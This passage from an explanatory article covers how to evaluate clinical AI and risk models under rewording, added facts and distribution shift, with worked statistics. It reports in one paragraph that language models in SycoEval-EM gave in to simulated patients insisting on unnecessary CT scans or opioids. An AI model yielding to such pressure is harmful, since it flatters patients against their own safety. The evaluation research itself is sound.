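| Diagnosis code J02.0 instead of the diagnosis in words | Amoxicillin | Unwarranted change |
| Past severe reaction to sulfonamide antibiotics | Amoxicillin | Unwarranted change |
| Past severe reaction to penicillin | An antibiotic unrelated to penicillin | Missed change, or a wrong new drug |
| Drooling and trouble breathing | Emergency care | Missed change, or a wrong new action |

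The sulfonamide edit detects systems that switch drugs whenever the word "allergy" appears. Such a system would pass the penicillin test for the wrong reason and fail this one. With edits to units and codes, anyone can check by arithmetic or in a code book that the two versions mean the same thing. These edits also suit conventional risk models, which are unaffected by tone but can wrongly treat 101.3 as a Celsius temperature.

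How a risk model should respond to a new fact depends on the patient's starting risk. If a warning symptom is twice as common in patients with a condition as in those without it, finding the symptom doubles the odds of the condition, p/(1 − p). A patient at 12% moves to about 21%, one at 6% to about 11%, and one at 3% to about 6%. With a threshold of 10%, only the patient at 6% should get a new recommendation. This symptom should change the recommendation only for patients who start between about 5.3% and 10%. An evaluator who tests only cases outside that range cannot find out whether the model misses warranted changes.

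### Rewriting patients' messages

Gourabathina and colleagues ran a large test of the wording half of the design. From 1,954 cases they made 6,232 scenarios, each a version of a case. The cases came from a medical forum on Reddit, a set of cancer patients' messages with summaries of their records, a test of clinical reasoning, and exam-style questions that included dermatology. Ten physicians gave 7,356 readings, three for each scenario they covered. Five language models answered three times each, and the majority answer counted. Physicians and models answered the same three separate yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order a test, referral or other medical resource. The researchers took these questions from their own 2025 study.

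GPT-4o rewrote the cases, following instructions and worked examples. Some rewrites swapped the patient's gender or removed it. Others made the tone more colourful, with an occasional "really" or "very", or more uncertain, with an occasional "maybe". The edits were mild. In one forum post a woman's arms "sometimes hurt" when she sneezed, and in the colourful version they "really sometimes hurt". The researchers changed the tone of only the forum posts and cancer messages, which are in a patient's voice. Physicians had labelled 223 of those cases, so the tone results are based on far less material than the total of 6,232.

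| | Accuracy on unaltered cases | Average loss when gender changed | Mean change where the physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 2.2 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 3.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 10.4 points | −13.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | 2.2 points | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | 15.0 points | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | 3.3 points | −1.3 points |

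Rewriting cases in a colourful tone lowered most models' scores more than changing gender did. GPT-4o lost 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.91. The fair baseline is the unaltered cases from the same two sources, which were harder than the rest. Using the average for all four sources instead would put Qwen's loss at 19 points. On the fair baseline, the published breakdown implies a loss of about 5 points for both the physicians and Llama-3.3-70B, so not every model was less stable than the physicians on this rewrite.

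The physicians' scores are hard to compare with the models' because the right answer for a case was the majority of three physicians' readings of the unaltered version. Each reading therefore counted towards the answer it was scored against. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on average under that rule. The physicians lost this advantage on the rewritten versions, so their score should have dropped a little even if rewording had no effect on them. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because a physician who recognised a case might have repeated the earlier answer. Gourabathina and colleagues report that no physician saw more than one version of a case, but it is hard to see how that held for cases with five versions, since three readings of each version make 15 and the panel had ten members.

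MedGemma-27B's answers barely changed, but this stability means little. Always giving the more common answer would have involved no changes at all and scored between 83.8% and 85.5% on these decisions, well above MedGemma's 74.2%.

The paired design also helps rule out the patient's stated gender as the cause of one accuracy gap. MedGemma was less accurate about who should come in when the patient was a woman, and it was still less accurate on those same cases after the gender swap, when they described men. If stated gender had caused the errors, the gap should have reversed, so something else in those cases is the likelier cause.

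### When a rewrite changes the meaning

A rewrite can carry clinical meaning even if its writer didn't intend it to. People who sound frightened are sometimes sicker, and people who hedge sometimes have milder symptoms, so a doctor might reasonably respond to tone. In two of the rewrites, only a few words add this kind of meaning.

In one case, a cancer patient described a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The uncertain version said "some difficulty swallowing" and was otherwise almost the same. The physicians wanted an appointment and further tests or referral for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations for the uncertain version. In the other case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch. The uncertain version called the lunch "possibly spicy" and said it "could be contributing" to the pain. All five models then recommended a test or other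 resource that none had recommended before, while most of the physicians wanted none for either version.

The swallowing flip looks like a plain fault, since painful swallowing for a week in a cancer patient needs attention with or without the word "some". The stomach flip is more arguable, because a weaker harmless explanation is a slightly better reason to look for another one. (The physicians' majority also said that the stomach patient should both manage at home and come in. Three separate questions allow that combination, but a test with a single list of actions would not.)

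Changing a patient's gender raises a similar problem, since many illnesses are more common in one sex. Before changing gender, Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases that contained any of a long list of terms, such as pregnancy and prostate cancer. The list does not cover heart disease, which affects both sexes but at different rates.

Their main defence was the repeat analysis on the physician-stable subset, the cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change. They built this subset separately for each decision and recalculated the baseline on the same cases. If a rewrite had added information that mattered, the physicians should have responded to it too. Yet the models still lost accuracy. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average, but its accuracy on one decision, who should come in, fell much further under uncertain tone, from 96.0% to 86.6%.

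The subset is good evidence about the models, but it is poor evidence of how much steadier physicians are, because selecting cases on which the physicians' majority held more or less guarantees that physicians will look stable. If the researchers had instead kept only the cases on which GPT-4o never changed its answer, GPT-4o would have looked perfectly stable and the physicians would have looked less stable.

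The filter removed roughly 9% to 26% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the decision, and many of those may have been contested cases that the rewrite never altered. On unaltered cases, the physicians agreed with their own majority 90.5% of the time. At that rate, a second group of three similar doctors independently reading the same text would reach a different majority in at least 6% of cases, or in 19% if all the disagreement came from a minority of pure toss-ups. Removing contested cases probably also removes many where the models would flip, so the remaining losses may understate the problem.

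Gourabathina and colleagues call those losses a conservative lower bound on sensitivity to surface features, which seems a little too strong. The majority of three yes-or-no votes can stay at "yes" while the doctors go from certain to doubtful, so some rewrites in the subset may still have changed the clinical picture. For stronger evidence, an evaluator could show clinicians the two versions side by side, without any model answers, and ask whether the difference should affect care. Edits to units and codes avoid this problem.

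### From an accuracy loss to a flip rate

None of these losses is a flip rate, since repaired answers offset spoiled ones, but on a yes-or-no decision each loss does set limits on the flip rate. If accuracy falls from A to A′, and both are above 50%, then

A − A′ ≤ flip rate ≤ (1 − A) + (1 − A′)

The flip rate reaches its upper limit when the system corrects every answer that was wrong at first and all the errors after the rewrite are new. GPT-4o's fall from 96.0% to 86.6% therefore means that between 9.4% and 17.4% of its answers flipped. This range is fairly narrow because few answers were wrong at first. In the physician-stable subset, Qwen2.5-32B fell from 78.5% to 67.1% under colourful tone on whether patients could manage at home, so its flip rate could be anything from about 11% to 54%.

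Only the paired answers can narrow that down. A full analysis would also subtract the variation between repeated runs, which was probably small here because the researchers used low temperatures and took the majority answer from three runs.

### Adding a fact that rules out the usual drug

Cho and colleagues tested the clinical half of the design with ClinPivot. They generated its questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between diseases, drugs and symptoms. One type of link records that a drug treats a disease. Others record that a drug is unsafe with a condition, interacts with another drug, or is used off-label, meaning outside its approved purposes.

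A program first picks a disease and one of its listed treatments. It then adds a single fact to the patient's case, such as a second illness or another medicine, and works out the answer again from the links. If the new fact rules out the original drug, the right answer becomes another listed treatment that nothing rules out. In an invented example, propranolol can prevent migraine but is unsafe in asthma, so adding asthma to the case could make topiramate the right answer. Some questions instead include an off-label drug as a tempting wrong answer, and the original treatment remains correct. The program fills the other answer options with ruled-out drugs, off-label drugs and drugs closely related to the right one. A language model then screens the questions for coherence and can reject them but not change their answers.

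On ClinPivot's 2,015 test questions, the six large models scored on average 30 points lower than on MedQA. Some of that gap reflects how easy MedQA has become for such models. On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, they scored between 75.2% and 82.0%, on average only 14 points higher than on ClinPivot. The order of the models also changed: DeepSeek R1 came second on MedQA and fifth on ClinPivot. But each ClinPivot score has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, so the true order of models ranked next to each other could easily be reversed.

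Cho and colleagues' narrower measure, "pivot sensitivity", is how often a model avoids a drug that the new fact has ruled out. A program that picked at random from a list containing that drug would avoid it at least half the time. Qwen-3-8B avoided it only about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that the link between the disease and its usual drug biased the model towards the unsafe answer.

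Decision-style training raised this figure to about 62%. A comparison version that presented the same medical facts as ordinary questions and answers raised the model's MedQA score from 90.1% to 92.1% but left pivot sensitivity at 39.9%, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot fully explain the low sensitivity.

Qwen-3-8B answered 62.5% of all ClinPivot questions correctly, but at most 41% of those in which the original drug is banned. Both figures can be true only if the original drug is still allowed in more than a third of the questions. A clinic would learn much more from separate scores for the two kinds of question.

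Another gap is that Cho and colleagues score only the edited cases. A wrong answer is a failure to respond to the new fact only if the model chose the right drug before the edit. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 edited cases wrong, but would have got 20 of those wrong without the edit too. Only the other 15 are failures to respond to the new fact. Running the unedited cases as well would separate the two groups, but would double the number of queries.

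If the graph is missing a drug risk, the answer key can count an unsafe drug as correct. For example, topiramate raises the risk of kidney stones. If the graph lacked that link, topiramate would still be an acceptable answer for a migraine patient with asthma and a history of stones, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The graph also leaves out dose, severity of illness and the patient's preferences, and Cho and colleagues note that its answers are not ranked by clinical guidelines. A score of 69% therefore does not mean that 31% of a model's recommendations are dangerous. Pharmacists' scores on the same questions would help show how much of the shortfall comes from the answer key.

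### Matching cases that need a test with cases that do not

In a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and colleagues compared whole cases instead of editing single facts. They tested six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments that add little value. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ's *AI y tế ‘thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót’*, they wrote 225 scenarios, with ten per recommendation in which the right advice was against the intervention and five in which the patient needed it. Each model answered every scenario three times, giving 4,050 answers.

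An interview with Ariel in ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* includes an example of two patients with back pain. A young man who has had lower back pain for two weeks, since helping a friend move house, does not need a scan, but a woman who once had breast cancer and has new back pain that gets worse at night does. A model that gets both right can tell a routine case from an alarming one, but because the patients differ in age, sex, history and type of pain, the result doesn't show which detail it responded to. To find out, an evaluator would have to give the model the woman's case with and without the cancer history, and then with and without the night pain.

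The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports that the models recommended an intervention in 5.4% of answers where none was needed, and wrongly advised against a needed one in 0.6%. Most of the unnecessary recommendations were about two topics. Models recommended an ultrasound for a small thyroid nodule found by chance in 42.8% of answers, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) for a low-risk patient in 28.3%.

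The models should have held back in 2,700 answers, 180 on each of 15 topics. These percentages imply that about 146 of those answers recommended something unnecessary, including 77 thyroid ultrasounds and 51 ECGs. The other 13 topics had about 18 errors in 2,340 answers, which is under 1%.

Doctors disagree about the thyroid nodules. UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses* reports the researchers' explanation that two American professional bodies take different approaches to scanning them. If an evaluator marked these cases "either acceptable", the error rate would fall from 5.4% to 2.7%. Most of the ECG recommendations came when the patient reported palpitations. Many doctors would investigate that symptom, so some of those recommendations may be defensible too.

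The 5.4% is also an average across models that differed widely, so it does not describe any particular product. Laban told The Jewish Chronicle that the models' rates of unnecessary testing on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80%.

Whether the unnecessary tests matter more than the missed care depends on how each is weighted. If missing needed care is weighted as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary test (B = 9 and H = 1), then missing care for 0.6% of patients who need it does as much harm as ordering unnecessary tests for 5.4% of patients who don't, assuming equal numbers of both. The 0.6% figure is uncertain because it represents only about 8 answers out of 1,350. Ariel told ynet that models rarely changed their recommendation between runs, so those 8 may come from only three or so combinations of model and scenario. Tuổi Trẻ also reported that another AI system graded the answers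 before physicians reviewed them.

### Insistent patients, leading questions and newer models

The Choosing Wisely scenarios had no patient who kept asking for the test, and the researchers list this as a question for further work. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests it in emergency care, with simulated patients who try to persuade the model to give them something they should not have. Models gave in to requests for CT scans 44.0% of the time and to requests for opioids 27.2% of the time. The suggested explanation is that models give less weight to delayed and uncertain harms, such as radiation or a worrying chance finding, than to the immediate dangers of opioids. The percentages alone cannot test this hypothesis.

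Pressure adds no new symptom or test result, so on the medical facts alone, a switch from refusing the scan to ordering it is unwarranted. Insistence may also reveal what the patient values, which is a separate kind of perturbation. An evaluator can't turn the 44% into a flip rate without knowing how often the same models order the scan when nobody asks for it.

The evaluator's question is also part of the input. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 29 models on 19 short mental-health cases, compared an open request for advice with questions about whether there were any medications, therapies, procedures or apps to recommend. The models separately rated the options for each case. Of the 777 options that appeared in at least 5% of responses to the specific questions, 136 had an average rating below zero, meaning the models scored them as poor first choices. More than half of those 136 were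 procedures. A box labelled "procedure" on a product's screen has the model answer the same kind of question, so testers should use the product's own prompts.

This audit also includes newer models than those Gourabathina and colleagues tested, and newer models behave differently on some tasks. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that agreement with United States guidelines on preventive care was markedly better in newer models and also depended on the style of prompt. GPT-4o's loss of 10 points under colourful tone is therefore weak evidence of how much a current model would lose.

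Across the 29 models in *Curbside Chatbots*, 3% to 14% of each model's recommendations were options that it had rated below zero for the same case. Only GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the very old GPT-3.5 never did this with the open question. A model that agrees with its own ratings is not necessarily right. Only 4% of Qwen3-8B's recommendations were options that it had rated below zero, but 15% were options that the other models had rated below zero.

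## Changing the patient population or the clinical setting

A conventional risk model has a fixed formula, so it gives the same recommendation for identical patient records, even at another hospital or five years later. A distribution shift can still matter if staff or software record the same patient differently, different patients arrive, or the recommended action is no longer the best one.

A change in how data are recorded can change an individual patient's recommendation, so the test should be paired, with the same patients recorded both ways. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a study close to this design. Researchers gave a commercial melanoma detector images of the same skin lesions before and after marking them with a surgical pen. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it classed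 as harmless, differed by up to 40% depending on the marking.

When the patients are different, the evaluator has no paired cases to compare and can only compare how often the system recommends each action. Part of any difference may come from the mix of patients. Suppose a system sends alerts for 5% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk patients. If 20% of patients are at high risk, the overall alert rate is 12%. If that share grows to 30%, the rate should rise to 15.5%. If the observed rate is 18%, the mix does not explain the remaining 2.5 percentage points, and a change in how data are recorded could be one cause.

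Whether the advised action is still best depends on outcomes, so an evaluator can't determine it by counting recommendations. The evaluator has to find out what happened to patients in the new setting, check the model's calibration there, and estimate the regret from following the old advice.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the data changes. Here, X is what the record contains about a patient, and Y is the outcome, such as having influenza. In covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the probability of Y for a given X stays the same. In label shift, the frequency of Y changes but the distribution of X for a given Y stays the same. In concept shift, the probability of Y for a given X changes.

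The changing age of COVID-19 patients is an example of covariate shift. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a study of United States data in which the ages of recorded cases kept shifting throughout the pandemic. If a 70-year-old with given symptoms was as likely to die as before, a model's estimates would stay correct, but the number of patients above its threshold would change. The average death rate would also change, and if it fell because patients were younger, an observer could wrongly credit better treatment.

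Influenza produces label shift every winter. Suppose a model was built when 5% of patients with a cough had influenza, and the share is now 10%. The odds of influenza have risen by a factor of about 2.1, and if the illness looks the same as before, each patient's odds should rise by that factor. A patient with a predicted probability of 8% therefore has an actual probability of about 15.5%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the model should now recommend treating this patient, but it still recommends waiting because the patient's record contains no information about the season.

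Finlayson and colleagues illustrate concept shift with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A study of cardiovascular risk predictions in England found that the predictions had become badly calibrated over time, most likely because statin use had spread. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 12%, which was once correct, but the true risk for such patients is now 9%. With B = 9 and H = 1, the model still recommends treatment, and following that recommendation results in a regret of 0.10.

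Real shifts rarely fit one of these definitions. Zhou and colleagues point out that none of the usual assumptions can be guaranteed in the medical data they study, and that patients, outcomes and which data are missing may all change together. Changes in how hospitals record diagnoses can also look like changes in disease. When the United States government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell, mostly because hospitals were labelling patients differently. An evaluator who trusted the codes would conclude that a sepsis model had begun to miss most cases.

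To tell a recording problem from a clinical one, researchers can undo the recording change and see whether performance recovers. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital switched record systems, from CareVue to MetaVision, because the new system stored the same measurements differently. When researchers changed the inputs so that equivalent measurements matched, the model worked across both systems.

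### Testing on later years and at other hospitals

The tests a hospital can run depend on the data it has from the new setting. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by whether that data is labelled, unlabelled or missing. If the hospital knows the outcomes, it can measure performance directly. If it has records but no outcomes, it can still compare alert rates, but it has to estimate performance indirectly, for example from how confident the model is or how often several models agree. If it has no data from the new setting, it can only examine properties of the model and its original data, such as how large a shift the model could withstand.

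Most published tests mix patients from all years and set some aside at random, so the model is tested on years it has already learned from. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the 23 papers in the 2022 proceedings of one conference on health and machine learning took time into account. One reason is that data owners often remove dates from medical records to protect privacy.

Their alternative, EMDOT, simulates launching a model in each possible year. For a 2012 launch, it trains the model only on patients up to 2012, tests it on other patients from 2012, and then tests it on everyone from each later year. It does this once with all earlier data and once with only the latest four years. The six data sources cover cancer, COVID-19, intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. In several of them, random splitting made models look better than they would have been in use. Training on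 all past data was often best, but in some datasets training on only recent data did better.

EMDOT scores models by AUC, which can miss flipped recommendations, so evaluators using this design should also record alert rates and calibration for each year. Testing on past years covers only the kinds of shift that have already happened.

Models often perform much worse when tested at other hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts that scored above 98% in a pilot study and below 89% in a trial across several hospitals. A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients. The scores alone don't explain either drop. Another model detected hip fractures on X-rays partly by recognizing which scanner the hospital had used, and its performance fell sharply when researchers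 compared patients with matching scanners and order dates. A test at a second hospital with the same scanners might have missed that weakness.

The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-system company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) reports that the model was in use at hundreds of hospitals when an outside validation, published in 2021, found that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed. Epic later revised the product, so the finding does not describe the current version. A gap between a vendor's figures and an outsider's also does not prove that a shift in patients or setting occurred, because the two may define sepsis or count alerts differently. The example still shows why a hospital should use its own patients' data to test the version it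 runs.

### Six models before and during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, one hospital's sepsis model sent more than twice as many alerts as before, and the hospital switched it off. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues looked for similar problems at two German hospitals. They used records of about 190,000 stays at a community hospital in Nürtingen and 181,000 at a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers, most of whom work for the company Dedalus HealthCare, built separate models at each hospital for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. They trained the Nürtingen models on data up to 2017 and tested them on data from 2018 to 2021. They trained the Bad Oeynhausen models on data from 2017 and 2018 and tested them on data from 2019 to 2021. The study used only past records,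 so no clinician acted on the alerts.

The AUCs of all six models barely changed, and the researchers report no loss of performance or surge in alerts during the pandemic, but the yearly figures from Nürtingen look less reassuring.

| Nürtingen | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rate, kidney injury | 22.4% | 22.6% | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| Alert rate, delirium | 10.8% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
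| Alert rate, sepsis | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| AUC, sepsis | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

Sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model sent 45% more alerts, or about 53 more per 1,000 patients. The rise began before the pandemic and continued steadily, so "no surge" is accurate, but a hospital would still have noticed the extra work. Much of the increase in kidney injury alerts may be justified, because the condition rose from 14.6% to 17.6% of patients. At Bad Oeynhausen, alert rates stayed almost flat, with the sepsis model at 12.8% in both 2019 and 2021.

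Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the extra alerts came from longer records, since staff entered more observations each year, which would be a change in recording. But records also grew longer at Bad Oeynhausen, where alert rates did not rise, so length alone cannot explain the increase. A paired test could help identify the cause. The evaluator would take the 2021 patients, thin out their records to the 2018 level and run the model on both versions. Any flips between versions would come from the added observations, and the rest of the increase would have some other cause.

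Calibration drifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers shrank the kidney-injury dataset and made the condition artificially rarer, but neither change produced the same drift. They suggest that the labels may explain the difference. The kidney-injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from billing codes at discharge, which depend on how staff choose to code.

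To judge whether any of this affected decisions, they used decision curves, which plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. For a threshold t and N patients, of whom TP have the condition and get an alert and FP get an alert without having it,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit did not differ significantly between any two years, and the researchers conclude that the models kept their clinical usefulness. The way net benefit is calculated may explain why the extra sepsis alerts made so little difference. At the Nürtingen sepsis threshold of about 2.7%, one missed case counts as much as about 36 false alerts. If all 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were false, they would lower net benefit as much as missing about 1.5 of the 17 sepsis cases per 1,000. A loss of that size is hard to detect statistically when sepsis is so rare. This estimate also depends on the threshold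 being realistic, and false alerts could be far more harmful if nurses begin to ignore alerts. The researchers also adjusted the data so that each condition was equally common in every year, so the comparison leaves out the effect of real changes in prevalence.

### The smallest shift that overturns a conclusion

Tests on real data cover only observed shifts. A reverse test starts from the conclusion and looks for the smallest change in the population that would overturn it. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) proposes a way to measure that change for any estimated quantity whose sign matters, such as the average benefit of a treatment.

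They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a population made up of groups, with original shares p₀ and new shares p, it is the sum of p × ln(p/p₀) over the groups. It is 0 when nothing has changed and grows as the shares move apart. With P₀ as the original population and θ(P) as the average effect in population P, the s-value is

s = sup exp(−KL(P‖P₀)) over all P for which θ(P) = 0

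"Sup" means the highest attainable value, which comes from the population closest to the original among those where the effect vanishes. An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough to erase the effect, while a value of 0 means no reweighting of the original patients can erase it.

Suppose a treatment has a benefit of +2 in group A and −1 in group B, and each group makes up half the patients. The average benefit is +0.5. If A's share is a, the average is 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1, which reaches zero when a is one third. The divergence is then

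(1/3) ln((1/3)/(1/2)) + (2/3) ln((2/3)/(1/2)) = −0.135 + 0.192 ≈ 0.057

and s = exp(−0.057), or about 0.94. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability, so by their guide this conclusion is fragile.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler show that the s-value can be found without searching every possible mix of groups, even when there are many groups. It equals the minimum, over a single number λ, of the average of exp(λZ), where Z is each group's benefit. In the example, this average is 0.5e^(2λ) + 0.5e^(−λ), which has a minimum of 0.945 at λ = −0.23. Multiplying each group's share by exp(λZ) at that λ gives the new mix, in which B is twice as large as A. This calculation lets only the group shares change. If the mix of patients within each group can also change, the s-value can only be higher.

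An s-value measures something that a larger sample does not fix. Gupta and Rothenhäusler computed it for four small textbook datasets that share the same fitted slope and the same p-value of 0.002. The s-values were 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. They also analysed a job-training experiment from the 1970s with 722 participants. The programme raised earnings by an estimated 820 dollars on average, but changing only the mix of ages, of education levels or of earlier earnings could reverse the sign. The reversal was not purely theoretical, since one part of the sample had an estimated gain of 1,637 dollars and the rest an estimated loss of 848. (The loss has a standard error of 657, so it could be chance, but the gap between the two parts is harder to dismiss.)

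Estimating the effect at a new site may be more useful to a hospital. Once the s-values show which characteristics matter most, the evaluator needs only their averages at the new site, such as average age, and can reweight the old patients to match. In the job-training data, this estimate was closer to the observed effect than the old estimate was.

The s-value applies to advice given to a whole population, such as "treat everyone with this diagnosis". It has little relevance to a system that can tell group A from group B. A patient in group A gains 2 from treatment whatever the proportion of group B patients, so the best advice for each person stays the same when the mix changes. A high s-value may therefore be a reason to give each group separate advice.

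### The smallest shift that makes performance unacceptable

Namkoong and colleagues apply the same idea to a system's performance. The evaluator chooses a loss R, such as an error, and the highest average loss y that would be tolerable. The stability measure is the smallest KL divergence that brings the average loss up to that level:

I = inf KL(Q‖P) over all Q for which the average of R is at least y

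Here P is the original population and Q is the shifted one. A larger I means a more stable system, which is the reverse of the s-value. Suppose a model errs on 10% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the population and on 40% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 16%. The overall rate reaches a limit of 20% when the group with the higher error rate grows from a fifth of patients to a third, which gives an I of about 0.05.

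In their health-care example, Namkoong and colleagues used a United States survey of people on low incomes. They trained three kinds of model on 2015 data to predict whether a person had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They set the error-rate limit at 44% and allowed only ten core characteristics to shift, including sex, health status and home visits by health workers.

| Model | Error in 2015 | Stability (higher is better) | Performance in later years |
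|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 | Fell substantially |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 | Held steady |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 | Held steady |

The measure identified the model that later failed, which the 2015 error rates could not do. That model relied too heavily on the number of home visits, and the survey's figures for these changed a great deal. But the size of the differences in score was misleading. The failing model scored only slightly below the random forest, while the random forest scored far below logistic regression but later performed about as well as it did. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may be too pessimistic for such fine comparisons. They also prove that when losses have a long tail, stability becomes harder to estimate as the limit moves further from current performance, because the estimate comes to depend on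 a few extreme cases.

Since R can be any loss, an evaluator could use regret instead of the error rate and look for the smallest shift that makes average regret intolerable.

Both of these measures only reweight patients whose records stay the same. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the records change as well. For each original record, the cost of a perturbation is

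θ₁ × w × (distance the record moves) + θ₂ × φ(w)

where w is the record's new weight, which starts at 1, and φ is a penalty for changing it. Their method finds the cheapest combination of altered records and altered weights that raises the average loss to a chosen limit. The evaluator sets θ₁ and θ₂. An infinite θ₁ forbids altered records and brings back the earlier measures, while an infinite θ₂ forbids reweighting.

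They applied this to neural networks that predicted death among 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients. A network trained to withstand altered records was the most stable when the calculation put a low penalty on altering records, and one trained to give more weight to high-loss cases did better when the penalty on reweighting patients was low. So a claim that a model is "robust" needs to include the kind of change it withstands. But the training and test patients came from the same ten weeks in 2020, so the study does not show whether either kind of training would have helped in a later wave. The calculation also alters each feature by a numerical distance, which makes sense for a mismeasured temperature but makes less sense for a yes-or-no item such as diabetes, where an intermediate value has no clinical meaning.

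### Which shifts matter to the decision

With enough patients, a statistical test will detect almost any difference between one year's data and another's, but most differences do not call for new advice. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) propose directly testing regret, which is how much worse the existing decision is than the best one available under current conditions. Their test, RADAR, applies to a decision that an organisation optimised once and then left in place. It raises an alarm only if regret exceeds a chosen tolerance.

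The organisation may never have written down how it weighed its aims, so RADAR first infers the weights by finding ones under which the existing decision was the best choice at the time. Similarly, a hospital that treats everyone above 10% risk is acting as if B/H = 9. RADAR then uses half of the new data to find the best decision under those weights, and the other half to compare that decision with the existing one. Using the same data for both steps would bias the comparison, because the new decision would partly fit chance patterns in that sample.

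If a model's estimates are now a third too high, a patient it puts at 12% is really at 9%. A calibration test on a large hospital's records would detect this easily. But with B = 9 and H = 1, the advice is wrong only for patients with estimates between 10% and 13.3%, whose true risks lie between 7.5% and 10%. If their risks are spread evenly across that range, the average regret from treating them is 0.125 each. Averaged over all patients, regret is 0.005 in a hospital where 4% of patients fall in that range and 0.025 in a second hospital where 20% do. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same calibration error would justify changing the rule only in the second hospital.

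Zheng and colleagues have not tested RADAR on clinical data. In one experiment, a shop divides its shelf space between clothing, shoes and accessories, and product images represent demand. The harmful shift changed the best division of space. In the harmless shift, customers wanted different items within each category but the same amount of each category, so the best division stayed the same. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 50 runs at the largest reported shift.

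| What the test looks for | Alarms, harmless shift | Alarms, harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Regret above the tolerance (RADAR) | 6% | 68% |
| Any change in the data | 100% | 66% |
| A change in the data's averages | 100% | 14% |
| A change in the cost of the existing decision | 6% | 4% |

RADAR's advantage over the general test is that it raised few false alarms. It missed about a third of the harmful shifts and detected no more of them than the general test did. Tracking the cost of the existing decision failed because Zheng and colleagues chose a shift that made a better option available while barely changing the cost of the old one. A hospital that monitors only its error rate could miss the same kind of change, such as a better treatment becoming available while the old one works as well as before.

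They also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which the city left unchanged from December 2011 to March 2019. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm at every check. RADAR raised its first alarm in June 2016, four and a half years into that period. The zones that replaced them cut the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a better plan existed by then. This is a single case analysed after the event, and there is no way to know whether June 2016 was the right time to raise an alarm.

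Two of RADAR's steps would be harder in medicine. The test has to work out the loss from each alternative decision, but a hospital never sees what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so it would have to estimate that from trials or comparable patients. The existing decision may also reveal too little about preferences. Suppose a clinic treats every patient with a certain complaint, and their risk is 12%. Any treatment threshold below 12% fits that policy. If the risk then falls to 8%, the policy is still right for a clinic whose threshold is 5% but wrong for one whose threshold is 11%. Zheng and colleagues show that more data cannot resolve such a case, so someone has to ask the clinicians or the patients what they want.

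### Whether the smallest shift is a plausible one

The reverse tests find the mathematically smallest shift, which may never occur. KL divergence depends only on the groups' shares, not on who is in them. In the two-group example, a divergence of 0.057 could mean that smokers fall from half of patients to a third, which could easily happen between two clinics, or that women do, which would be odd in most general hospitals. With many characteristics, the smallest shift can also involve combinations that no real clinic would have.

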